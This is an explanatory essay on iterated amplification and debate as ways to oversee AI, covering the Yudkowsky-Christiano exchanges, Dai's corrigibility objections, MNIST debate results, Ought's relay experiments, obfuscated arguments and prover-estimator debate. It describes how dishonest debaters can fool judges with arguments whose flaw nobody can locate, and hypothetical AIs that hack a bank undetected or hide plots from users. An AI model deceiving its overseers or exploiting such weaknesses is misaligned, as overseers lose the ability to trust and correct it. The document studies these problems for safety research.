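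Yudkowsky doubted that individually sensible steps of thought would add up to a powerful and safe intelligence. In a 2018 discussion of Christiano's research agenda, he argued that speech and writing leave out much of what makes people intelligent. His example was a person of average intelligence who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it. He did not think such a person would be a complete general intelligence, even given any reasonable amount of time to reason.

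A group of low-bandwidth overseers could store its games and have some members look for patterns in them, in effect carrying out a written procedure for learning Go. But Christiano defines a core by what it could do if used often enough, and a core could meet that definition yet need too many steps for any training process to approximate the result. Yudkowsky's objection is about what is possible with limited resources, so showing that the overseers would eventually succeed doesn't answer it.

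Yudkowsky also argued that the plan is circular. If designers could inspect each step and tell whether the steps would together produce an intelligent, corrigible and aligned system, they would already know enough to build that system directly. He compared IDA to building an aeroplane by first making birds, then joining the birds into platforms and the platforms into larger platforms. Adding more birds would not produce an aeroplane unless the builders understood aerodynamics, in which case they would not need the birds.

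Christiano appears to have accepted this as a good reason to expect amplification to be hard. The same discussion includes a reply to the claim that IDA would then be unnecessary. A program that searches every possible continuation of a Go game would play perfectly with unlimited computing power, but nobody could run it. AlphaGo Zero needed both training and a search method that would be perfect with unlimited computing power. Similarly, knowing how to split up reasoning might be necessary but not sufficient.

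The comparison with Go supports a role for IDA once a good procedure exists, but it gives less reason to expect that people will find one. The rules of Go make it easy to describe a perfect but impossibly slow player, whereas Alice's team would have to discover how to split up reasoning about cities, leases and philosophy.

### Whether training can find corrigibility

Yudkowsky thought corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than the whole of human values. But he expected this core to be very hard to find by training on human-labelled examples, because deferring to someone else conflicts with most other ways of thinking.

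He illustrated this with a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number. It acts on this belief even when this puts it at a disadvantage, never corrects it, and otherwise reasons normally. Yudkowsky thought a fairly simple design for such a mind exists. But 51 is 3 × 17, and nearly everything else the mind knows about arithmetic would tend to lead it to discover this. Even with thousands of human-labelled examples of how to behave if 51 were prime, training would be very unlikely to produce a mind that kept the belief as it grew more intelligent.

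A trained system might similarly defer to people at first but find reasons to stop as it thinks further. Yudkowsky noted that natural selection shaped humans without making them defer to natural selection, and he doubted that a chain of agents, each training a slightly more intelligent successor, would avoid this problem.

Christiano's advice to overseers in his exchange with Wei Dai bears on this problem, although he wasn't answering Yudkowsky. He wanted corrigibility to be part of every query that involves choosing a plan. For example, an overseer could ask for the fastest *corrigible* way to make the user toast, or for a way to make toast together with its advantages and drawbacks, but should never ask simply for the fastest way. If planning leads to the idea of stopping the user from interfering, the overseer should recognise that step as bad. This may require a larger tree for the same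 performance, but Christiano hoped that the trained model wouldn't need much more compute.

The toast example could go into the overseer's manual unchanged, but the manual would need to cover much more. Christiano said in the same exchange that he did not know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

In his replies to Yudkowsky, he said he didn't think training had to match people's intentions exactly. He hoped for a model that never fails in a way people can't recover from, even in the laboratory, and that could do this by staying far away from anything irreversible. This would work if leaving such a wide margin doesn't make the intended task much harder, and if training can distinguish models that leave one from models that would sometimes fail catastrophically.

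Yudkowsky also expected that such a complicated recursive method would take far longer than six months to make reliable. Christiano replied that researchers could try many versions on small systems, where failure would do little harm. He compared the work to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of effort at first but can later provide stronger protection by running the same algorithms with larger settings. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment was this kind of problem, and believed Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it was not.

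Another participant doubted that avoiding disasters could be separated from doing the task well. An AI that helps to prevent a nuclear war would make many small decisions, and many of them could be bad for the same reason. Voting cannot correct errors that share a cause. A shared core makes such failures more likely, because every copy that receives a given query uses the same entry, so one bad answer can affect the same kind of decision throughout the tree.

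## Abilities lost when no one sees the whole task

Even a good core for reasoning would leave out some of what people know. Wei Dai's example is translation. A fluent translator has learned how two languages correspond from the many phrases she has met in both, but she can't state most of this knowledge as rules.

Christiano describes what a translator has learned as a model of a function f, which turns a phrase x in one language into its translation f(x). The translator can run the model by reading x, but she can't see how it arrives at f(x), so she can't divide its work among other people.

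The French sentence "Il a posé un lapin à sa sœur" translates word by word as "He put a rabbit to his sister", but a French speaker who reads the whole sentence knows it means he stood her up. If one overseer sees only "a posé" and another sees only "un lapin", neither has any reason to think of a missed appointment.

Idioms are still among the easier cases, because someone can list them. Translating "you" from an English novel into French is harder. Whenever one character says it to another, the translator must choose between the familiar "tu" and the formal "vous". She may feel that two characters would switch to "tu" after a certain scene but be unable to say what in the previous forty pages made her feel that.

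### Falling back on a dictionary

Christiano concedes that translations will get worse if no translator ever reads a whole sentence. After enough rounds of amplification, the system may have no knowledge of French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary.

He thought translation could improve. In a forum discussion, he suggested that overseers could first turn the source text into an explicit representation of its meaning, then turn that representation into the target language. They would split up each sentence, as in the example of the undisciplined children, and also ask whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom. With more amplification, the representation could include finer points such as connotation.

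Christiano's confidence came from a kind of game in which someone names a task that seems hard to split and he proposes a way to split it. He found it very hard to get stuck. This is weak evidence because the trees of subtasks are too large for anyone to write out, so nobody has checked that the proposed pieces would combine to produce a good translation.

Another participant objected that this method requires the system to learn linguistics before it can translate. Machine-learning systems had learned to translate by training on pairs of matching sentences, but they had not learned to apply linguistic theory. If a safe system must first learn a harder ability to gain an easier one, it will lag behind its competitors even if it eventually learns both. Christiano agreed that iterated amplification has this limitation in general. He said that without this limitation the problem would be mostly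 trivial, because researchers could do all their alignment work inside the tree and let the result determine how to build a safe AI.

Correcting mistakes is also harder. When a customer sends back a bad translation, ordinary training can adjust every part of a neural network that contributed to it. Someone debugging a hand-written translation program can judge whether each intermediate result sounds right. The overseers no longer have a sense of what sounds right, so they can't judge intermediate results this way.

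One participant in the discussion suggested working backwards from the corrected sentence. At each point in the tree, an overseer would ask how the answer to each subquery would have to change to make the final result correct, then repeat the question one level down. If overseers visit each point once, a round of correction takes about as much work as the original translation. But some errors may come from a mistaken idea in linguistics that all the overseers share. The participant conceded that the system might have to reinvent linguistics to recover from such an error halfway through a task, though customers' corrections could help.

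### Asking someone who knows

Christiano's other remedy is for the system to get the missing knowledge from outside sources, including human experts. It would learn a good policy for using these sources and store what it learns from them in its memory. He points out that this memory could hold as much as an ordinary system would have learned from the same material.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai objects that overseers who read only short, tested snippets would do little beyond carrying out literal instructions, so it is unclear why anyone should prefer them to an ordinary machine-learning system that studies the same sources.

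His other objection is that consulting a human expert creates a dilemma. Suppose the system sends a human translator a 300-word passage. She can use everything she knows, but if the passage contains an attack, it may corrupt her, and the system will then learn from a corrupted expert. If the system sends her ten words at a time, she is safer, but her knowledge is as hard to draw on as the overseers' was, because the restriction on reading has moved from them to her.

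Moving the problem has some value. The translator is outside the tree, and the overseers still read her replies only in snippets, so a harmful passage can't spread through her to everyone else as it does among overseers who read freely. The damage may be limited to a bad translation. The system could also compare versions from several translators, which would catch a careless translator but not an attack that works on all of them.

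The dilemma is weakest where people have already written down what the system needs. Existing translations of novels and treaties weren't made at the system's request, so its requests can't have corrupted the translators. Saunders mentions a related possibility, that the overseers could reason about when it is safe to use training data from people who are not secure against attacks. Such data is plentiful for translation, but there is much less about what a particular user would want in a new situation, where the system may have to ask a person.

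Even a large archive doesn't help unless something learns from it. Overseers who read it in snippets must work out explicitly what a child picks up by listening. The system could instead gain the ability by having an ordinary learning program read the whole archive, but it would then depend on a model that the overseers may not understand, which is Dai's first objection.

### Recognising a picture from single pixels

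People recognise a cat in a photograph almost instantly, without any steps they could report. This makes image recognition a hard test for overseers who are allowed to look at only a few pixels. But Christiano thought they could do it, based on a game he had played three times.

In the game, two debaters see a picture and try to convince a judge who can't see it. One might say that it shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears. If the other disputes this, the first makes a simpler claim, for instance that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images, since overseers could follow the same chain of claims in reverse, from pixels up to the cat.

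Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* to train AI systems through debates of this kind, with a human judge deciding which system gave the most true and useful information. They also built a website where people could play the picture game. Each debater could talk to the judge, draw rectangles on a blank version of the picture, and reveal one pixel per debate.

One pixel is enough because each debater can threaten to reveal a pixel that the other lies about. Suppose Alice honestly says that the picture shows a cat and that the middle of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob is arguing for a dog, so he says that the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to invent another explanation or make a false claim about a pixel that Alice can reveal. If he doesn't use his own pixel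 to challenge a claim about a colour, he in effect admits that the claim is true.

Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found that lying was extremely difficult as long as the players knew what they were doing, and that the honest player usually won. They left a formal experiment with human players for later.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Their formal experiment used no people. The researchers first trained a neural network to act as the judge. Its task was to identify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, using only a few randomly chosen pixels from the pen strokes. It guessed correctly 59.4% of the time from six pixels, and a second judge trained on four pixels guessed correctly 48.2% of the time.

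The debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels from the strokes, three each in the longer game and two each in the shorter. The judge then decided which digit fitted the revealed pixels better. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose pixels to mislead the judge.

The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible wrong digits, and counted the picture as a win for the honest player only if that player won all nine games. In a harder version, the liar didn't have to name a digit beforehand and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

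| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest player wins, liar names no digit | Honest player wins, liar names a digit first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The liar does much worse after naming a digit because the honest player can concentrate on refuting that digit. A liar who has claimed an 8 can't switch to a 3 when the pixels make an 8 look unlikely.

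The lies that still worked were mostly about 8s and 9s. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was particularly easy, and Irving and colleagues think their rules were probably the reason. The honest player could have refuted an 8 by showing that part of its outline was empty, but the rules let players show only pixels from the strokes.

The results show that a weak judge can learn much more from a few well-chosen pixels than from a few random ones, even when an opponent chooses half of them. They are much weaker evidence about whether overseers could recognise a digit that nobody has seen whole, because the honest player saw the whole picture and was assigned the correct digit. Both players also chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations and consulting the actual judge on the outcomes, and the judge had learned from labelled pictures what digits look like.

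The judge's inputs were also not very small by the standard of low-bandwidth oversight. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and a stroke pixel can have any of 255 shades. That allows about 7 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of four pixels and about 9 × 10²⁸ sets of six. Real handwriting would produce only a small fraction of these, but an attacker could send any of them. Christiano felt safe with 10⁸ inputs and unsafe with 10³⁰, so the number of possible inputs with six freely chosen pixels is close to the number he considered unsafe.

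*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reports that Kovařík used debate that year to train an image classifier. This brings debate closer to a working training method, but the debaters can still look at the image.

### From debating a picture to classifying it

Christiano's inference from the game to amplification depends on following the debate in reverse. This is hard because overseers who start from pixels have to find out which of many possible claims matter, while a debater who sees the cat already knows that its ears are worth mentioning.

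Suppose five levels of claims separate "this is a cat" from a single pixel, and each claim could rest on any of 20 simpler ones. A debate follows one path of five steps. Overseers who had no idea which path to take would face 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible paths. They could reduce this number by reusing answers and discarding unpromising claims early, but they would need some way to tell which claims are promising.

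Irving and colleagues describe this difference as an apparent advantage of debate. Debate can work even when nobody could think of the right subquestions, because the debaters find them. Their example is choosing the best holiday destination. If a person can compare any two places, a debate needs only two statements, since one debater names a place and the other names a better one if it exists. Amplification has to work through a tree of comparisons, which would be about ten levels deep for 1,000 destinations. The advantage disappears if designers train the part of the amplified system that asks subquestions to expose errors by the part that answers them. The system then contains something like a debater, which must be able to read more than a snippet.

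A low-bandwidth overseer may struggle even to judge a debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive ones at a time. In theory such a judge can still be very powerful, just as someone who knows only the rules of Go can check that each move is legal and count the score at the end. But the researchers suspect that human judges working this way may be weaker or make more mistakes, because it feels less natural.

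### Two faces that look alike

One participant in the discussion of Saunders's post accepted that the game might work for cats and dogs, but thought it depended on the judge understanding how cats and dogs differ. The participant's counterexample was photographs of two people who look alike. Someone who knows both people can reliably tell them apart by subtle differences in their features, but may be unable to explain those differences from memory.

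A claim such as "this is Anna because her eyes are closer together" helps a judge only if the judge knows, or can check, that Anna's eyes are closer together than her sister's. Someone who recognises Anna at a glance may never have noticed this. As with translation, they can use what they know only when they see the whole face.

Overseers with labelled photographs of both sisters could try comparing the distance between the eyes, the width of the nose and hundreds of other measurements, and keep those that separate the two sets. They might therefore be able to tell the sisters apart, but they would have to discover the difference from data, and their own ability to recognise faces wouldn't help.

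Combining the measurements may also be hard. Perhaps no single feature separates the sisters, and people recognise them from twenty slight tendencies at once. Irving and colleagues note that debate explores one line of evidence at a time. A debater can sum up the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, which works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple rule such as addition, but they say it is not clear that this gives the right result in general. If a wide nose suggests Anna only when the person isn't smiling, a judge can't evaluate the nose without knowing about the mouth.

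### What it takes to understand a user

Dai argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that the lost abilities include those an overseer needs to be helpful at all. Losing only separate skills like translation would be tolerable, because the system could hire a translator.

One ability lost is understanding requests. Natural language is full of ambiguity, and people with a shallow knowledge of a language often don't notice that a sentence has a second meaning. Dai expects overseers who read only short snippets to take requests too literally and misinterpret them without realising it.

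He then asks what he does when he tries to be corrigible. He builds a model of the user from all the information he has and his background knowledge about people, and uses it to understand the request better. When he decides what to do, he weighs what the user asked for against what the user cares about and considers right, and he gives the most weight to leaving the user in charge. He can't observe much of the knowledge and judgement he uses for this, and if he can't say how he does it, he can't write it down for overseers who will see only pieces of the task.

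Suppose a man asks his assistant to cancel the subscriptions he doesn't use. One of them pays for his elderly father's emergency alarm, which nobody has set off in three years. A person who reads the whole list will probably pause at the alarm without deliberating. In a group of overseers who each see only a snippet, one may confirm that an entry is a subscription and another that it hasn't been used in three years, and the group may then cancel it. To prevent this, an overseer has to ask of every entry what would happen if it were needed after being canceled, since no overseer knows which entry is the alarm.

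The system could learn what being helpful involves from people outside it, but Dai's dilemma is most severe here. To find out what an outside person takes "keeping a user in control" to mean, the system would have to show that person realistic situations in some detail, and these inputs are the most likely to contain something corrupting. Dai concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that he saw no clear way to do it.

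### Failures of intent and failures of competence

Dai illustrated the worry with an imagined AI that he asks to make money for him. The AI doesn't know that hacking into a bank is against his morals, so it hacks into one without being detected.

Christiano replied that this is a failure of competence, not incorrigibility. The AI would be incorrigible if it had avoided detection because it knew Dai would otherwise correct it, or if it had cut back its usual ways of informing him and asking for feedback. Christiano thought it much more plausible that designers could prevent these failures, because they require the AI to actively do something. He also thought that a competent system would easily avoid robbing banks, and that one such mistake would not be nearly serious enough to stop the system from correcting itself over time.

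Christiano applied the same distinction to a harder case, in which an AI runs simulations that contain suffering minds because it failed to work out that its user would object. He called this a moral error by an AI that is still trying to do what the user wants. By contrast, an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is not trying to do what people want, and it keeps the plot secret because it knows they don't want it.

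Saunders drew the line between intent and competence differently. He thought the bank robbery was a failure of intent, since the AI had formed an approximate model of the user's morals and then optimised for it too hard. It could have avoided this without understanding the user any better, as long as it knew that optimising for an approximate model can go wrong and that it should ask before acting. In his example of a pure failure of competence, the user has no objection to robbing a bank but doesn't want to go to jail, and ends up there because the AI underestimates the police.

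Saunders's view is in one way more hopeful than Dai's, because the overseers could learn a short rule like "ask before acting on a guess about what the user values", but not a rich model of the user. They would still have to recognise which actions rest on a guess, since an AI that asked before every action would be safe but nearly useless.

After this exchange Dai wrote that he had "seriously misunderstood" what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano's list of what a corrigible system does includes helping people make better decisions and clarify their preferences. Dai had thought this required at least near-human ability to model users and detect ambiguity. Christiano explained that he meant a system that helps with these things as well as it can, whatever its ability. He accepted that his original post was unclear, and described Dai's post as a reasonable but not decisive objection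 to his best idea at the time of how amplification could work. Dai added a note at the top of his post saying that he and Christiano use "corrigibility" somewhat differently.

The correction removes the claim that a literal-minded system can't be corrigible in Christiano's sense, but leaves open whether anyone could use such a system safely. Dai argued that an AI much worse than a person at modelling its user must either refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano was not convinced that such an AI would be more dangerous overall, because understanding the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is. He also did not expect a system of human-level ability to be worse at modelling people. He thought this skill would depend mostly on the trained model's capacity and how it uses that capacity, not on the overseers' limits early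 in training.

Christiano's definition of alignment by intent therefore isn't enough to show that an AI is safe. In the discussion of translation, he said that expecting a good outcome, or even ruling out a catastrophic one, also requires assuming that the AI can notice certain things. For example, if a plan scores well because it would kill someone, the AI must be able to notice that the plan would kill someone.

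### How serious the honest mistakes would be

How much this matters depends on how many disasters could result from honest mistakes. A participant who writes as zhukeepa expected many, because much of what people know is hard to put into words. One example is an awkward friend who took slips of paper with clever replies on a date and read from them when he didn't know what to say. It is easy to tell him to leave the slips at home, but much harder to explain what was wrong with them so that he avoids all similar mistakes. zhukeepa feared that passing a person's judgement through many well-meaning assistants like this friend would badly distort that judgement.

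Christiano agreed that people have much unspoken knowledge but didn't think an AI had to share it to be safe. He thought honest mistakes that were both subtle and catastrophic would be quite rare. An AI may need great sophistication to decide whether to sign an agreement that binds someone permanently, but it needs little to recognize that signing is a serious step and that it should ask first. He thought zhukeepa was imagining an AI that was very intelligent in some ways and implausibly stupid in others.

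Another participant asked why that should be implausible, since nobody knew whether overseers who read only small inputs could reason about everything. Even if they could, they might need far more rounds of amplification for some subjects than for others, so at any given stage the system could be excellent at engineering and poor at understanding people. This seems a fair answer, because splitting up tasks is more likely to remove tact and a sense of what someone really wants, which mostly don't come in explicit steps, than mathematics and programming, which already do.

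### Seeing more or seeing less

Saunders described designers as choosing between two risks. Overseers who may read more could be generally competent, and could even predict well which actions would leave the user in control, but they might stop wanting that. Overseers restricted to a small set of queries could keep their good intentions but lack competence, and so lose control of events by mistake. He thought ordinary machine learning, if pushed hard enough, would eventually fail on intent too, even if designers had trained it to produce good outcomes.

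Saunders thought IDA needs a guarantee that the system never deliberately works for a bad outcome, even in the worst case. For avoiding bad outcomes in general, he thought good average performance was enough, because no system with limited resources could guarantee more. He was uncertain whether there is a middle point at which overseers are both secure and competent enough.

A limit on snippet length can provide both safety and capability if it is long enough for every necessary ability but too short for attacks on a careful overseer. If attacks begin at 15 words and the most demanding necessary ability needs 12, a limit of 13 words works. If attacks begin at ten words, no single limit does. Nobody has measured either number, and the length needed varies a great deal between abilities. Two words are enough to recognise that "no pets" excludes a dog, whereas a translator may need forty pages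 to choose between "tu" and "vous". A workable limit is more likely if designers can assign the abilities that need long inputs to outside experts, but the dilemma about corrupting those experts restricts how far they can do so.

Dai still included the subject among his concerns in November 2025, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to make clearer to researchers and decision-makers. It has separate entries for corrigibility and IDA, and links to his 2018 post. He offers the list as a partial guide to problems that may need further explanation, and does not claim that each one is unsolved. In a companion post, *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he says some of them have become easier for others to recognise over the years.

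## Experiments in which each worker sees only part of the task

Dai and Christiano argued about low-bandwidth overseers mostly from examples that nobody could run in full. Since 2018, several groups have divided real tasks among workers who each saw only part of the task. The workers were people at first and language models later.

These experiments can test three abilities: carrying out a division of the task that somebody else designed, designing one, and continuing to cooperate when an input contains an attack. A group can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, workers can do long addition from a table that they could not have devised themselves.

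### Programming in ten-minute turns

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment that Ought ran from September to November 2018. Programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the problem and started a program and a shared document of notes. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this took over. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

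The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. That is 12 hours per solved problem, while Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes alone. But the 12 hours include the time spent on unfinished problems, many of which got little attention. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people, and the average was about seven turns. Ought never measured how long the same players took alone, so Goldhaber and Evans say only that the relay was "probably" less efficient.

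One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Some players began marking which parts of their notes others could skip, and some spent entire turns tidying the document.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours in total on one problem. They made substantial progress but never fixed a single line of code that wrongly recorded the first digit of each number as unused. Finding such a mistake often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and players could rarely do both in ten minutes.

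The relay therefore tested whether people can divide a task when none of them has time to understand all of it. The players mostly failed, but this is weak evidence against amplification. They had little practice and worked in a chain, whereas an amplified system would use a tree with far more workers. In 2019 Ought moved on to software called Mosaic, which arranges subtasks in a tree and shows each person only one.

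### Judging one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can recognise a false claim about a text by checking small pieces of an argument for it. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false (the expert was at least 90% confident which). The expert then argued for the claim using quotes from the review, even if the claim was false, and another expert added quotes against it.

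In the larger arguments, quotes supported several subclaims, and the subclaims supported the main claim. The judges did not see the review. Some saw one subclaim with up to 200 characters of quotes for it and 200 against. Others saw the main claim with up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, and had to assume the subclaims were true. At least four people estimated the probability of each step, and the method accepted a main claim only if every step passed.

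Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 claims, of which 24 were true. It then looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true.

| What the judges saw | Correct classifications | True claims accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% |
| The claim and quotes | 65% | 36% |
| Single steps of a two-level argument | 69% | 42% |

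These percentages overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. Two other settings for the two-level arguments gave 59% and 55%, and calling every claim false would have given 51%. Ought also could not show that two levels worked better than one. This matters because amplification relies on splitting the task further to make up for what each worker doesn't see.

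The mistakes show what the judges missed by seeing only quotes. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the quotes supporting it, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A person who read the whole review could tell that the reviewer meant immature adults, partly because one of the activists had finished college. But the evidence was scattered over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and it was hard to find a 200-character quote that would correct the impression.

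True claims had the same problem. One reviewer praised a film by describing scene after scene of a decent woman putting up with rude people. The whole paragraph is clearly favourable, but a reader can't tell much about the film's quality from any single sentence.

Judges were also bad at noticing what an argument was missing, which contributed to eight of the nine false claims they accepted in one setting. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad *about the politics*. The reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotes, and quoting could not show what the argument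 lacked.

The experts had read the whole review before dividing the task, like the honest player in the MNIST debates, who saw the whole digit. They also chose claims to suit a two-level argument. The judges therefore only had to check a division of the task that someone else had designed. The judges faced misleading arguments, since 25 of the claims were false, but nobody tried to make them stop cooperating.

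### When every step looks right

A more careful judge could have found the gap in the argument about the banned film. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report a worse problem from debates they organised at OpenAI in 2020. Two people argued for different answers to a physics question before a judge who knew little physics. As in the picture game, they narrowed the dispute to smaller and smaller claims until they reached one the judge could assess.

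Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has many steps, only a few of them wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can only say that any given step has a small chance of being false, which sounds like a weak objection.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors and splits this claim in two, saying that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one half is false but can't tell which without learning something about the factors. If the debaters choose a half and split it again, they face the same problem. Barnes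 and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest debater can explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They could not find a similar way to expose the physics arguments.

They also give a general method. Suppose Dan wants to defend a false claim F. He picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false and that neither debater can settle. He then asserts "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. In formal logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false, so if A is false, the only false statement is "A". If A is true, the only false statement is "if A, then F", because F is false. Dan can split both statements again with a slightly more elaborate version of this method. After ten rounds he has 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false. A judge who examines one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of picking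 the false one.

Judges can't reject every argument of this form, because honest ones can look the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each already had around 30 statements with less than half of the tree complete. A mistake in any one of many statements could have undermined the whole argument. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

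In amplification, the equivalent is a tree with subqueries the model cannot answer. According to a reply to a reader of their post, nobody can always tell such a tree from a good one without working through all of it. Testing the overseers for attacks would not help, because an obfuscated argument doesn't corrupt anyone. Every overseer honestly judges one snippet, and in Dan's case 1,023 of the 1,024 judgements are right. Voting doesn't help either, since all the copies are equally unable to recognise the false statement.

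A limit on reading makes this problem harder to avoid, because an argument made of shorter statements needs more of them. The limit doesn't cause the problem, though, since debaters could read everything and still not find the flaw. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the related point that an AI system's computation may be short in a form that another AI can check, yet far too long to write out in steps that a person can check.

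Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for flaws at random, or robust enough that only many flaws together would overturn it. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. For example, an experienced engineer may be right to feel 90% sure that a design will work, but be unable to write down steps that justify that confidence to a layperson.

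### Putting odds on every step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. In the last round, a human judge decides a question small enough to answer directly. Alice gets a reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's first estimate of the main claim. After that, she gains points only when she correctly predicts the direction of his error.

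Suppose Alice has hidden one false statement among ten and doesn't know where it is. Bob gives each statement a 90% probability of being true, so whichever one Alice picks, he is probably only ten percentage points off. If she hides the flaw among ten statements again in the next round, he will be only one point off. She gains almost nothing, and Bob can still give her main claim a low probability.

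To win with a true claim, Alice must be able to answer every question that could come up in her argument, and the argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, at each step and for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when the answer to each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If exactly that many, chosen at random, were always wrong, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would always fail, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion instead needed all of 100 subclaims to be true, and exactly one, chosen at random, were always wrong, each subclaim would have only a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion would always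 fail, so ρ = 100.

If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, she will lose on average, because the rules provide no way to distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. This errs on the side of safety but reduces capability. The reduction could be large for overseers who read snippets, because tasks such as adding 1,000-digit numbers depend on every one of many small steps. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could provide proofs that a computer can check, leaving debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

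Stability also affects how much training the debaters need. With *d* levels of subclaims, they need on the order of ρᵈ debates before they get a useful signal. For five levels, this is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10. In the proof, each extra subclaim at a step multiplies the size of Bob's strategy by more than eight, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

The result is a theorem, with no accompanying experiment. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists and takes little more computation than Alice's. It doesn't show how to find that strategy, because the construction uses correct answers that nobody could feasibly compute. Bob also has to read whatever Alice writes, and only the human judge gets a small question. The theorem relies on the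 judge's answer, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they haven't solved.

### A million moves without a mistake

Language models make it much cheaper to try trees with many workers. In an early test, EleutherAI gave GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, arithmetic problems with nested brackets. When the model answered directly, it got 15.4% right with one level of nesting, 4.4% with two and 1.6% with three. Working in steps raised these figures to 66.4%, 39.5% and 17.2%. Accuracy still fell quickly as nesting increased, because one wrong step made the final answer wrong.

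In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues largely removed this obstacle for one puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate dropped to zero as more disks were added.

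Meyerson and colleagues instead made a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, for each move. Every call received only the same written strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the new arrangement, and the program passed both to the next call.

For each move, the program collected answers until one of them led every other by *k* votes. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. The vote then picks the right move with probability

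1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

To get the chance of finishing the whole puzzle, one raises this to the power of 1,048,575.

| Lead required | Chance of finishing if 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong | Chance of finishing if 1 answer in 100 is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no vote) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, because each additional vote helps so much. The team required a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without error.

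Voting worked well partly because the pieces were so small. Each move had only one right answer under the strategy, so the program could simply check whether answers matched exactly. If each worker had to produce 1,000 moves at once and got 1% of them wrong, two workers would almost never give the same sequence, and the paper's formulas imply that the total cost would be over 15,000 times higher. The workers also never talked to each other before voting, which avoids the danger in Christiano's scheme that a corrupted copy uses the discussion to corrupt the rest.

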